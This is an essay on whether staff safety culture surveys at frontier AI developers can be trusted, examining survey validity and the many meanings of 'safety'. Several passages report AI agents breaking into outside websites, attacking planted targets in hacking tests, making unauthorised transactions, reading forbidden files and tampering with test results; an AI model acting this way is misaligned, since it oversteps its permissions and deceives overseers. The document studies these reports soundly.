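# What AI company employees mean by "safety" when they answer safety culture surveys

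## Safety culture surveys at AI developers and the evidence needed to trust their answers

A safety culture survey asks staff how far they agree with statements about the way their organisation handles danger. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear operators have run such surveys for decades. The surveys are now reaching frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's Code of Practice for those models lists anonymous staff surveys among the signs of a healthy risk culture.

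A typical question might ask employees whether they agree that "safety is never sacrificed to meet a launch date." Suppose two employees of the same company both tick "agree". One works on the filters that stop a chatbot from producing disallowed text, and remembers a release that was delayed by two weeks because the filters were not ready. The other studies whether models pursue goals that their developers never intended, and is thinking of the tests for that behaviour, which the company has so far always finished before a launch. Their identical answers concern different hazards, and either employee might have ticked "disagree" if asked about the other's. Other colleagues may be thinking of product failures, or of criminals misusing the model. The results show only the percentage who agreed, so readers can't tell which hazards employees had in mind.

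Safety culture means the shared values, beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats serious risks. According to the National Academies, the US Federal Aviation Administration bases its idea of safety culture largely on the work of the psychologist James Reason, who in 1997 described an "informed" culture with four parts. In a reporting culture, people report errors and near misses, and in a just culture they can do so without fear of punishment for honest mistakes. In a flexible culture, authority passes to whoever has the relevant expertise when conditions change, and in a learning culture people draw the right lessons and act on them.

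Safety culture is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and can measure only through its effects. Each question or statement in the survey is called an item, and researchers combine the answers to many items into a score.

### Validity and its five sources of evidence

The standard reference on the validity of such scores is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of educational researchers and psychologists publish jointly. *Validity* (Bandalos, 2018) quotes its definition of validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation, and the same survey can support one interpretation but not another. For example, a manager may be able to conclude from a falling score that people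 feel rushed before launches, while a regulator may have no basis for concluding from it that one company guards against catastrophe better than its rival.

Bandalos imagines a test of extroversion built from items such as "People say I talk too loudly." If its developers defined extroversion as talking loudly, the test would measure what they claim, but a firm that used the scores to choose telemarketers would still do badly. Psychologists use the term "nominalistic fallacy" for the assumption that a test measures something because its name implies that it does. People can easily make the same mistake about a questionnaire with "safety culture" in the title.

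The 2014 edition of the *Standards* groups the evidence for an interpretation under five sources. Applied to a safety culture survey, they come to this:

- Content: do the items cover the whole of safety culture, and nothing foreign to it?
- Response processes: do respondents understand the items, and arrive at their answers, in the way that the interpretation assumes?
- Internal structure: do answers to different items correlate in the pattern that the theory of the construct predicts?
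- Relations to other variables: do scores rise and fall with things that ought to accompany safety culture, such as staff's willingness to report near misses?
- Consequences: does using the scores bring the intended benefits, and does any harm trace back to a fault in the survey?

Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, found that the *Standards* first treated response processes as an explicit source of validity evidence in 1999. The 1985 edition had mentioned them only as part of the evidence on constructs. They also argue that evidence on content and evidence on response processes belong together. Researchers usually gather content evidence by asking subject experts whether each item is relevant, and it is hard to see how experts could judge that without knowing how respondents interpret and answer the item.

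### What the answers alone cannot show

*Improving Survey Methods with Cognitive Interviews in Small- and Medium-scale Evaluations* (Ryan, Gannon-Slater and Culbertson, 2012) treats comparing respondents' interpretations of an item with its intended meaning as fundamental to judging a survey. Developers of psychological scales routinely run statistical checks, especially factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying attributes that would explain the correlations between items. These checks start from the ticked boxes, and a little algebra shows why they can miss the problem of the two employees entirely.

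Imagine a survey of ten items, all containing the word "safety", and suppose that each respondent settles on one hazard at the first item and sticks to it. Person *i*'s answer to item *j* is then

x_ij = q_i + e_ij

where q_i is how well that person thinks the company handles the hazard they have in mind, and e_ij is random noise, independent from one answer to the next. The covariance between any two items equals the variance of q. It is positive as long as people differ in their opinions, and nothing in it depends on which hazard anyone was thinking of. The ten items will hang together, and factor analysis will find a single factor.

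A survey can look more reliable when employees interpret "safety" differently. Suppose they rate how well the company handles the hazard they have in mind, using ten items on a five-point scale. Among people who share a reading, the underlying opinion, q, has a variance of 0.5, and each item adds noise with a variance of 1. If everybody has the same hazard in mind, the correlation between two items is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency across items, is 0.83. Now suppose half the staff think of content filters, which the company handles well (an average of 4.2), and half think of misaligned models, which it handles badly (2.8). The gap between the halves adds 0.49 to the variance of q, which raises the correlation to about 0.50 and alpha to 0.91. An analyst who saw only the second set of figures would conclude that the questionnaire worked well.

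Real answers are less consistent than those in the example. Some people will change their reading from one item to the next, which weakens the correlations, and the analyst will see noise without knowing where it comes from. Statistical tests can also show that two groups with matching overall scores answer an item differently. Padilla and Benítez note that the *Standards* direct researchers to examine content and response processes to explain such a difference. The most direct way to find out what respondents were thinking is a cognitive interview, in which people answer the items and report how they understood them.

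In a study described by Padilla and Benítez, Castillo and Padilla (2012) used interviews to test whether people who live alone and people who live with others answered the items on a "family support" scale through the same psychological processes. The interviews did not support that assumption. If the meaning of "family" can vary with a person's household, the meaning of "safety" probably also varies across moderation, reliability and alignment teams.

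Padilla and Benítez also say that evidence of this kind is critical when the proposed interpretation relies on respondents going through a particular mental process, or on groups not differing for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). A safety culture survey that compares teams or companies meets both conditions. Yet researchers seldom collect this evidence. One review that Padilla and Benítez cite found it in 1.8% of validity papers, and another found it in 14% of validation studies on medical outcomes, the field where it was most common. Their search of the literature since 1999 found 63 papers. No published study appears to have collected such evidence for safety culture items put to the staff of frontier AI developers.

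### Scores with no catastrophes to check them against

An industry with a long accident record can partly get around this gap. If airlines with low scores go on to have more accidents, the scores help predict accidents even when nobody is sure what the crews understood by each item. The accident record is then the criterion, meaning the outside standard against which the scores are checked. The psychologist J. P. Guilford stated an extreme version of this view in 1946, when he wrote that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates" (quoted in Bandalos).

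Frontier AI has no adequate outcome measure against which to check safety culture surveys. There are no data on AI catastrophes by company to compare with the answers, and the surveys are meant to help prevent such catastrophes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contrasts frontier AI with older high-risk industries, which improved their practices step by step by learning from accidents. Some of the harms that AI developers try to prevent could be irreversible or global, and an industry cannot learn from those by repetition.

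One could try to check survey results against counts of safety incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with two co-authors who also campaign on these issues, lists several incidents from that year. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Further incidents were later reported involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. These are serious, but they fall well short of the disasters that a safety culture survey should warn of, and OpenAI accounts for all of them. The count also depends on disclosure. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. A company whose staff report everything would have more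 incidents on record than one whose staff report nothing, so even a survey that worked perfectly might give higher scores to companies with more recorded incidents.

Bandalos recounts a 1946 warning about this temptation from Jenkins, who helped the US Navy develop tests for selecting combat pilots during the Second World War. Jenkins wrote that an investigator may accept a convenient, countable measure and discover only later that it captures a minor part of the performance that matters. Flying skill was easy to score, but judgment and emotional adjustment, which arguably mattered at least as much, were not.

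In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate measures of constructs that have no adequate criterion. The researcher writes down a theory of how the construct relates to other things, at least some of them observable, and tests the predictions that follow. They called this set of relations a nomological network. For the launch-date item, one prediction might be that teams that agree with the statement have more often postponed a release after a failed safety test. Another might be that agreement drops in the months after managers overrule their own testers.

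Both predictions depend on the researcher knowing what "safety" meant to the people who answered. Counting releases postponed after a failed misalignment test makes sense only if respondents had misalignment in mind. If they were thinking of crashes and fabricated answers, the relevant evidence is in the bug tracker. Without knowing which they meant, a researcher who finds no relation cannot tell whether the theory is wrong, the survey is poor or the staff answered a different question. A positive result is also less reassuring than it looks, because a generally careful company will tend to delay launches for both bugs and dangerous behaviour.

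A survey should help to show whether a developer that is careful about one hazard is also careful about others, so its design cannot assume this. Moderation, reliability and misalignment research compete for staff and computing time, and a developer under commercial pressure has good reason to deal first with the failures that customers notice. Some companies may be careful about everything, and for them the ambiguity of "safety" would do no harm, because any reading of the word would pick up the same trait.

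### The surveys that exist or are promised

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an independent nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has made the most direct attempt to survey frontier AI staff about these matters. Its survey is open to anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It covers awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and the channels for disclosing them, so in Reason's terms it is mostly a survey of reporting culture. The core part takes five minutes, and an optional extended part takes another ten.

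AIWI developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. The survey is anonymous, every question is optional, and respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI needs other ways to confirm that they work at an AI developer. It relies partly on how it recruits them and partly on what it calls "cognitive validation", which consists of trivial questions about the industry that only an insider could answer. Despite the name, these questions check who is answering and give no evidence about how an insider understood the rest of the survey.

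AIWI also tells participants that it does not compare or rank companies, so making an employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt it. This promise is sensible because it weakens the motive to slant answers and rules out company comparisons, which would need the strongest evidence that respondents understand the survey's terms in the same way. Pooled figures still need some of that evidence, since the percentage of staff across six companies who know of a concern they could raise is informative only if "concern" means roughly the same thing to all of them. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The latest publication on AIWI's *Research and News* page is dated 7 July 2026.

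A cruder survey shows how the meaning of an answer can change when it is reported. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about safety concerns. The figure comes from a firm called Movchan Agency and is weak evidence about the industry. The workers had said that they stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. The 82% would therefore include someone who kept quiet about a benchmark score they thought was inflated, but the headline mentions only safety.

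Other questionnaires go to the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) include a question on whether each company has a whistleblowing policy that covers its frontier AI staff. OpenAI linked to a public policy, xAI reported a non-public one, and Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. Such replies can at best show that a policy exists. They cannot show whether employees trust it, which is why employees need to be asked directly.

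Outside raters have given xAI's plan the most credit among the developers' own plans. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. They gave xAI 50% for risk culture, while eight of the twelve companies got 10% or less, and noted that only xAI's framework mentioned employee surveys. xAI also got marks for leadership's tone and for protecting people who speak up, which brought its overall culture score to 58%, compared with 16% for risk governance as a whole.

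The survey that earned the credit covers employees' forecasts about AI rather than safety culture. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework listing information that it "may publish", including a survey of employees' "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as capability gains and benchmark results. The versions that xAI (2025) issued in August and at the end of December kept this wording. Employees could answer the whole survey without revealing whether the company has ever delayed a launch for any kind of safety. The raters reasoned that surveys can help to build a risk culture. That is reasonable, since asking people where capabilities are heading may prompt them to think about the dangers, but measuring the culture would require different questions.

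The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 no longer lists an employee survey. Earlier versions also named safety culture as an example of the "systemic factors" that xAI might examine after an incident. The new version keeps the sentence about systemic factors but drops the example.

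## What "safety" can refer to inside an AI company

Employees who wonder which hazard the launch-date item refers to won't find a clear answer in their employers' documents. Before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI promised details of its "safety, security and alignment testing", which suggests that alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) is separate from safety. But when the model came out on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) covered alignment, along with protections against hacking and rules for teenage users.

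Employees can take "safety" to mean at least four things: content moderation, reliability, preventing misuse, or preventing catastrophic misalignment. Published documents show which meanings are in use, but they are only indirect evidence of what employees have in mind when they answer a survey.

### Content moderation

"Safety" can mean content moderation, which is stopping a model from producing offensive, illegal or otherwise disallowed output. The harm is in the text or image itself and its effect on the people who see it. Usually the model produces it because a user asked. The people who work on this write usage policies, train models to refuse, build filters and test them. They count any reply that breaks the policy as an incident, even if it involves only one user.

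Developers report their testing of each major model in a system card or model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes a measure named "Text to Text Safety", which checks the model's replies against Google's content policies. These cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Specialist teams outside model development also attacked the model by hand, and child protection experts set thresholds for the launch. Weapons, hacking and misalignment appear in a different table, headed "Frontier Safety", so a Google employee could learn two senses of the word from this document.

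OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter called "Model Safety", where the main measure is the share of responses and actions that do not violate OpenAI's policies. Fabricated facts, misalignment and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) have their own chapters or sections. Both companies also count the harmless requests that a model refuses, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

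### Reliability

Safety can mean reliability, in which case a safe product is one that works correctly. Harm comes from flaws in the model or the software around it that users encounter during ordinary work, and nobody has to intend it. Product and infrastructure engineers mostly handle this kind of safety, along with researchers who measure factual accuracy. They would count an outage, a leak of customer data or an invented drug dosage as an incident.

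Developers disagree about whether hallucinations, or fabricated statements, are a safety issue. Google lists them among Gemini 3 Pro's "known limitations", along with slowness and timeouts, and Google DeepMind's web page about frontier safety lists "safety, reliability, and helpfulness" as separate standards. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests of honesty in its "wide range of safety evaluations". These tests measure, among other things, how often the model makes up facts.

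Reliability is especially hard to separate from safety in medicine, where a wrong answer could injure someone. OpenAI describes HealthBench, a public test of chatbots' answers about health, as an evaluation of "health performance and safety". Under Google's policy on medical advice, the same factual error can also be a content violation. Reliability also comes up in plans for much larger dangers. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists hallucination and "poor reliability" among the tendencies to consider when choosing which large-scale risks to analyse.

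### Misuse

In the misuse sense, "safety" means preventing people from deliberately using a model to cause serious harm, such as by attacking with a biological weapon or hacking a power grid. At Anthropic, the Bio and Cyber teams tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities in their fields. An incident might be a user obtaining working attack instructions, or someone discovering a jailbreak that would let many users do so.

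xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses the model's "safety profile" along two axes, malicious use and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar division. One part covers misuse, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, or large-scale manipulation, and the other covers misalignment and the automation of AI research. Google limits the framework to risks it considers significant or severe and leaves the rest to its other responsibility practices. A chatbot that uses a racial slur has therefore failed on safety in the sense of Google's content policies, while its "frontier safety" is unaffected.

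If safety means preventing misuse, a model's safety depends on who can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes these safeguards for Mythos 5.1 and gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. An employee thinking about misuse would need to know who was going to use the underlying model before saying whether it was safe.

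Misuse and content moderation differ mostly in severity. Google's policy on "dangerous content" covers instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, and OpenAI's tests of known jailbreaks include biological and cybersecurity prompts along with violent ones. Someone who trains models to refuse requests could work on both kinds of harm on the same day.

### Catastrophic misalignment

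"Safety" can mean preventing catastrophic misalignment, which is large-scale harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such harm does not require a malicious user. At Anthropic, an Alignment Stress Testing team critiqued the other teams' findings on Opus 4.6's capabilities before the company decided which protections the model required. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so people in this field treat smaller events, such as an agent getting around the software monitoring it, as incidents when they might foreshadow one.

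Google's framework sets a threshold for models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI developed a test that gave models extremely hard hacking exercises. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and OpenAI planted a second copy in the surrounding infrastructure, where they were not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted copy in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

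Most of the misaligned behaviour that developers find today is far less dramatic, and much of it looks like poor reliability. OpenAI attributes misalignment in coding mainly to overeagerness and to interpreting users' instructions too permissively. It also tested models in simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions. Without a policy telling the models when to ask for approval, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for Astra. OpenAI reports these figures in its alignment chapter, but an engineer could just as reasonably classify an unauthorised purchase as a bug.

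### Security, fairness, mental health and speaking up

Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, such as those trying to steal a model's weights. Google's framework separates "security mitigations" from "deployment mitigations" such as safety training and monitoring. But Google also notes that security measures protect against a model copying itself out of the company, so security contributes to safety whether the word refers to misuse or misalignment.

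The boundary of "safety" can be arbitrary, as it is for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent may read and obey. Anthropic puts its tests for this under "agentic safety" and OpenAI under "robustness", while *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) treats it as a security problem. An employee who works on prompt injection might therefore consider the same work safety at one company and something else at another.

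Fairness and ethics overlap with content moderation. Anthropic's "standard set of safety evaluations" for Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests, users' wellbeing, and bias, while other chapters cover catastrophic risk. Google groups its content tests under "Ethics and Content Safety". But a model can treat political views or social groups unequally without producing any prohibited content, and some staff will consider that a matter of justice rather than safety.

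A long conversation can harm a user's mental health even if each reply looks harmless. OpenAI tests for this with simulated users who talk to the model at length about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It scores the model by the share of its messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, so it measures psychological harm much as it measures disallowed content. For users it believes to be under 18, OpenAI also trains the model to avoid romantic roleplay and not to offer itself as a substitute for real relationships.

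"Psychological safety" is about employees rather than models. Organisational psychologists use the term for a shared belief that people can admit mistakes or raise concerns without suffering for it, an idea closely related to James Reason's reporting culture. A safety culture survey has good reason to ask about it, but the questionnaire may then use the same root word for an employee's career in "I feel safe raising concerns" and for a model's behaviour in the launch-date item. METR's example framework avoids this overlap by putting a "healthy risk culture" under responsibility for risk, apart from "safety mitigations".

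### The dispute over what AI safety should mean

Scholars have proposed conflicting definitions of "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the "Safety Conception", which holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms include bias, invasions of privacy, misinformation, bioterrorism and rogue AI. The definition excludes some research, such as work on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate or how AI could improve political representation, because these questions are not mainly about reducing harm.

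Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but often speak and act according to a narrower one. The two philosophers therefore distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are using, from the operative concept, which determines how they actually apply a word. This is a problem for survey designers because an employee might define safety as preventing all harms from AI, then answer the launch-date item with only misaligned superintelligence in mind.

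One such narrower concept is the Catastrophic Conception, which reserves the term only or mainly for catastrophic risks from future systems. The argument for it is based on how severe those risks could be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's early organisations, argued that an AI system whose assigned objectives don't fully capture human ones would likely have incentives that conflict catastrophically with human objectives. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. If they are right, it makes sense to have a field, and a name, specifically for preventing that outcome.

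Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the restriction would separate similar kinds of research. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods work for small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The restriction would also reward researchers for how they describe their work, since if two papers contained similar experiments and only one mentioned future superintelligence, only that one would count as safety research. And a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules that would reduce harm now.

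They also consider the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophe. They answer that people in that field would rank every project by how much harm it could be expected to prevent. Work on catastrophic risks would then come first whenever it was expected to prevent the most harm, which they suspect would often not be the case.

That reply assumes that people can rank the projects correctly, which someone who favours the narrower term may doubt. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to carry out and assess on systems that already exist. They count this in favour of the broad definition, but it also suggests how work on measurable present harms could take up the money and attention. Conceptual argument alone can't settle whether a separate label prevents that, because the answer depends on how organisations behave.

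Another proposal treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk. This is attractive because the methods already exist and apply to both social harms and extreme ones. Weidinger and colleagues, whose 2023 paper Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss, hoped this approach would help coordinate the separate communities working on AI ethics and AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would exclude valuable work that isn't engineering, such as theoretical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, or proposals to license very large training runs. They too want the two communities to come together, and they conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

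Lin and colleagues, computer scientists at Ohio State University, want a clearer distinction between safety and security. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding intentional attacks. They mainly argue that the two require different tools, which they illustrate with a message sent over a network. A checksum, a short value calculated from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but an attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system can be well protected against data breaches but harm patients through biased advice. They expect clearer terms to help funders, regulators and researchers match each problem with the right expertise.

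They accept that the broad use of "safety" can serve public debate and high-level policy, and note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under the term. Their definitions would move much of what counts as misuse from safety to security, including one of the two axes on which xAI measures its "safety profile". Neither definition clearly covers someone who intends harm and obtains weapon instructions simply by asking, without attacking the AI system. "Safety" would also still cover both hallucinations and a takeover by misaligned AI, because both are unintended. A company that adopted these definitions would still need to tell survey respondents which one it meant.

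### Four truthful answers to the launch-date item

Whether an employee would call Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 "safer" than earlier Claude models depends on which meaning of safety they have in mind. The model gave undesirable responses to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Its net accuracy on factual questions was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, and higher than every other Claude model's. It was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection. An automated audit found less misaligned behaviour than in Mythos 5 and slightly more than in Opus 5. Anthropic also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

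The same thing can happen with the item "safety is never sacrificed to meet a launch date." An employee of a fictional developer who attended every meeting before its latest launch now answers the item on a five-point scale.

| Reading of "safety" | What the employee saw before the launch | Truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | The model failed its tests on self-harm content, and managers postponed the launch by two weeks until it passed. | Strongly agree |
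| Reliability | The model still invented legal citations. Managers kept to the date and listed the problem as a known limitation. | Strongly disagree |
| Misuse | The safeguards against hacking were late. Managers kept to the date but switched off the features that needed them. | Agree |
| Catastrophic misalignment | The model passed every test, as earlier models had, so nobody has yet had to choose between the tests and the date. | Neither agree nor disagree |

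All four answers describe the same launch, and the employee is neither confused nor dishonest. Because the statement includes the word "never," one sacrifice anywhere makes it false, so someone who takes "safety" to cover every harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, has to disagree. People with the broadest reading may therefore rate the company lowest, even if they saw the same events as their colleagues.

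### "Incident", "unsafe" and "the safety team"

Survey items about concrete events, such as "my colleagues report safety incidents promptly," are ambiguous too, because employees have to decide what counts as an incident, and that depends on the hazard. Anthropic recorded a low-severity incident when an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Google's framework refers to "incidents relating to our frontier safety risk domains", which are weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, and misalignment with the automation of AI research. A reply that encouraged a user to commit suicide would violate Google's content policies but fall outside those domains. An employee who runs servers may think of last month's outage. Employees thinking of different kinds of incident could all truthfully agree with the survey item while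 knowing little about the incidents the others have in mind.

OpenAI's Astra card uses "unsafe" in at least two senses. In the tests of disallowed content, an unsafe reply is one that breaks the company's policies. In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, a second model reviews certain commands that an agent wants to run outside its restricted environment and blocks those it judges unsafe, which may contain no objectionable language. An employee who agrees that "we would not release an unsafe model" could mean that the model refuses to write hate speech, or that it can be trusted with a company's files.

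To answer a survey question about "the safety team", such as whether it can delay a launch, employees have to decide which team that is. Google credits "internal safety, security, and responsibility teams" with helping to develop Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's account of how it assessed Opus 4.6 before release names the Bio, Cyber, Takeoff Intel and Alignment Stress Testing teams, none of which has "safety" in its name. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final decision on which protections the model required. An Anthropic employee could reasonably answer that the safety team has great influence, that it has no power to decide, or that there is no such team.

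Replacing "safety" with "alignment" would narrow the question but leave it ambiguous, because "alignment" can also refer to content moderation. In its 2026 report on responsible AI, for example, Google says it trains models to ensure they are "aligned with our content safety policies".

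## How an employee arrives at an answer

To answer a survey item, an employee has to work out what it means (comprehension), remember something relevant (retrieval), form an opinion (judgment) and choose an option (response). The psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski set out this four-stage account, now the standard one, in 2000. In the response stage, people may edit their opinion, for instance to avoid trouble, before fitting it to the options on offer.

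People don't always go through the stages in order. *Instruments for school self-evaluation* (Faddar, Vanhoof and De Maeyer, 2017) uses a similar three-stage scheme and notes that respondents can move from any stage to any other. For example, an employee who can't remember any "safety concern" may go back and read the phrase more broadly.

### One item, three employees

In this invented example, three employees of an AI developer respond to the item "We act quickly on safety concerns" on a five-point scale.

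Employees' answers begin to diverge at comprehension, when they interpret the question. A content policy specialist takes "safety concern" to mean a report that the model has produced something it shouldn't, and "we" to mean the policy team. An infrastructure engineer thinks of outages and data leaks, and takes "we" to mean the engineers on call. An alignment researcher thinks of signs that a model is evading oversight, and takes "we" to mean the executives, because only they can stop a training run.

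Each employee then recalls different events at the company. The specialist remembers last Tuesday, when a user reported a reply that encouraged self-harm and the team fixed the filter by evening. The engineer remembers two outages, both over within the hour, and a leak of customer logs that took three weeks to trace. The researcher can think of only one case, in which the executives took six weeks to reply to a memo about a model that had tampered with its own test results.

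Judgment is easy for the specialist, who has seen dozens of similar cases. The engineer has to weigh the outages against the leak, and decides that the leak was exceptional. The researcher has to generalise from one memo and decide what "quickly" means for a problem that nobody yet knows how to fix. Six weeks might be normal for a research question, though it would be unacceptable for an outage. The researcher concludes that six weeks was too long.

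The specialist ticks "strongly agree" and the engineer ticks "agree". The researcher disagrees, but the survey asks which team each respondent is on and the researcher's team has only five members, so the researcher ticks "neither agree nor disagree". The three answers average 4 out of 5, which suggests that the company responds well to safety concerns, although the only person who had misaligned models in mind thought the response was poor.

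### What steers people towards a reading

Daily work is probably the strongest influence, because it supplies the examples that come to mind first. Faddar and colleagues interviewed 20 teachers, principals and other staff at four primary schools as they answered a survey about their school. One item was the statement that everyone "observes other people's performance". The survey's developers meant that teachers sit in on each other's lessons to learn from them. One teacher agreed wholeheartedly because colleagues knew each other's timetables by heart and kept track of how many minutes of supervision each person had done.

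Recent or vivid events also affect answers. Another item, on whether staff saw identifying points for improvement as a threat, reminded one teacher of a performance appraisal that had felt threatening. A third teacher chose "agree" over "totally agree" on a different item because of an old argument with the maintenance staff, although the developers wanted to know only about the present. An AI company employee who took a survey in August 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would have had that kind of safety failure fresh in mind. The same person might have thought of something else in the spring, so an employee's interpretation of "safety" can change between surveys.

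Earlier questions can also affect how people understand later ones. A middle manager in the school study decided that an item was the same as the first one and reused the answer. In a safety culture survey, employees who have just answered several questions about harmful content might assume that the next question about "safety" concerns harmful content as well. Or they might reason that they have already covered harmful content, so the new question must be about something else. Designers can't tell which will happen just by looking at the questionnaire.

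Employees can also infer what "safety" means from a survey's title and sponsor. If a company's human resources department sends out a "Trust and Safety Survey", staff may think of the content moderation team, which is often called "Trust and Safety". If AIWI, the whistleblowing nonprofit, asked the same questions, they might think of dangers serious enough to report outside the company. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI company staff.

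When none of these clues helps, employees can assume that whoever wrote the survey uses "safety" the way they and their colleagues do. People normally make this assumption in conversation, and a word they use many times a day doesn't feel ambiguous. Experiments with much simpler words suggest that the assumption is often wrong and that people rarely notice.

### Experiments with ordinary words

In a 1997 laboratory experiment, the psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested whether people answer survey questions more accurately when interviewers can explain what the questions mean. Respondents answered questions about fictional people, so the researchers knew the correct answers. One question was whether a character called Pat had more than one job. Nearly everyone answered correctly when Pat babysat for one family, but respondents often got it wrong when Pat babysat for several,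 because the official definition counts that as a single job. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober 2000) reports that answers in such complicated cases were "almost 60 percent more accurate" when interviewers could clarify the question. Those interviews took more than three times as long.

The fictional cases were deliberately tricky, so the two researchers then tried real ones. Professional interviewers telephoned 227 people across the United States twice, about a week apart, and asked them the same ten questions about housing and recent purchases each time. In the first call, the interviewers refused to explain the questions. If a respondent was unsure, the interviewer could say "Whatever it means to you." In the second call, half the respondents were interviewed the same way, while the other half spoke to interviewers who could explain the official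 definitions in their own words.

The explanations made a large difference. Respondents who said they had bought something, such as furniture, had to list their purchases. In the first call, only 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions. In the second call, the figure was still 57% without explanations but 95% with them. Respondents also changed 21.8% of their answers when the second interviewer could explain, compared with 11.0% when the interviewer could not. One respondent corrected the number of people living in the home from five to four after learning that the survey excluded a sister who was away at college.

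Very few people realised that they needed help. The interviewers who could explain the questions had encouraged respondents to ask whenever they had the slightest doubt, but in the calls that Conrad and Schober transcribed, respondents asked about only 6 of 165 questions. The problem remained even though government agencies had pretested all ten questions. An online safety culture survey resembles the strict interview, since nobody is there to explain the items or notice a misunderstanding.

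These were factual questions, whereas most safety culture items ask for opinions. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, also examined opinion questions and found that the benefits of clarification did not depend on the type of question. A bigger difference is that the agencies had published definitions of "job" and "furniture". Interviewers cannot explain what a survey means by "safety" if its designers have never decided.

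In 2000, Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad began publishing on how people interpret survey questions about smoking, a subject that seems hard to misunderstand. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (Schober et al., 2018) covers 131 interviews in which people were asked what they had taken the questions to mean and then took the survey again with standard definitions. Most gave the same answer about whether they had smoked 100 cigarettes in their lives, but 12% changed theirs. A 12% change would matter in many staff surveys, and "safety" leaves far more room for disagreement than "smoking". Giving people a definition also didn't always clear up the misunderstanding.

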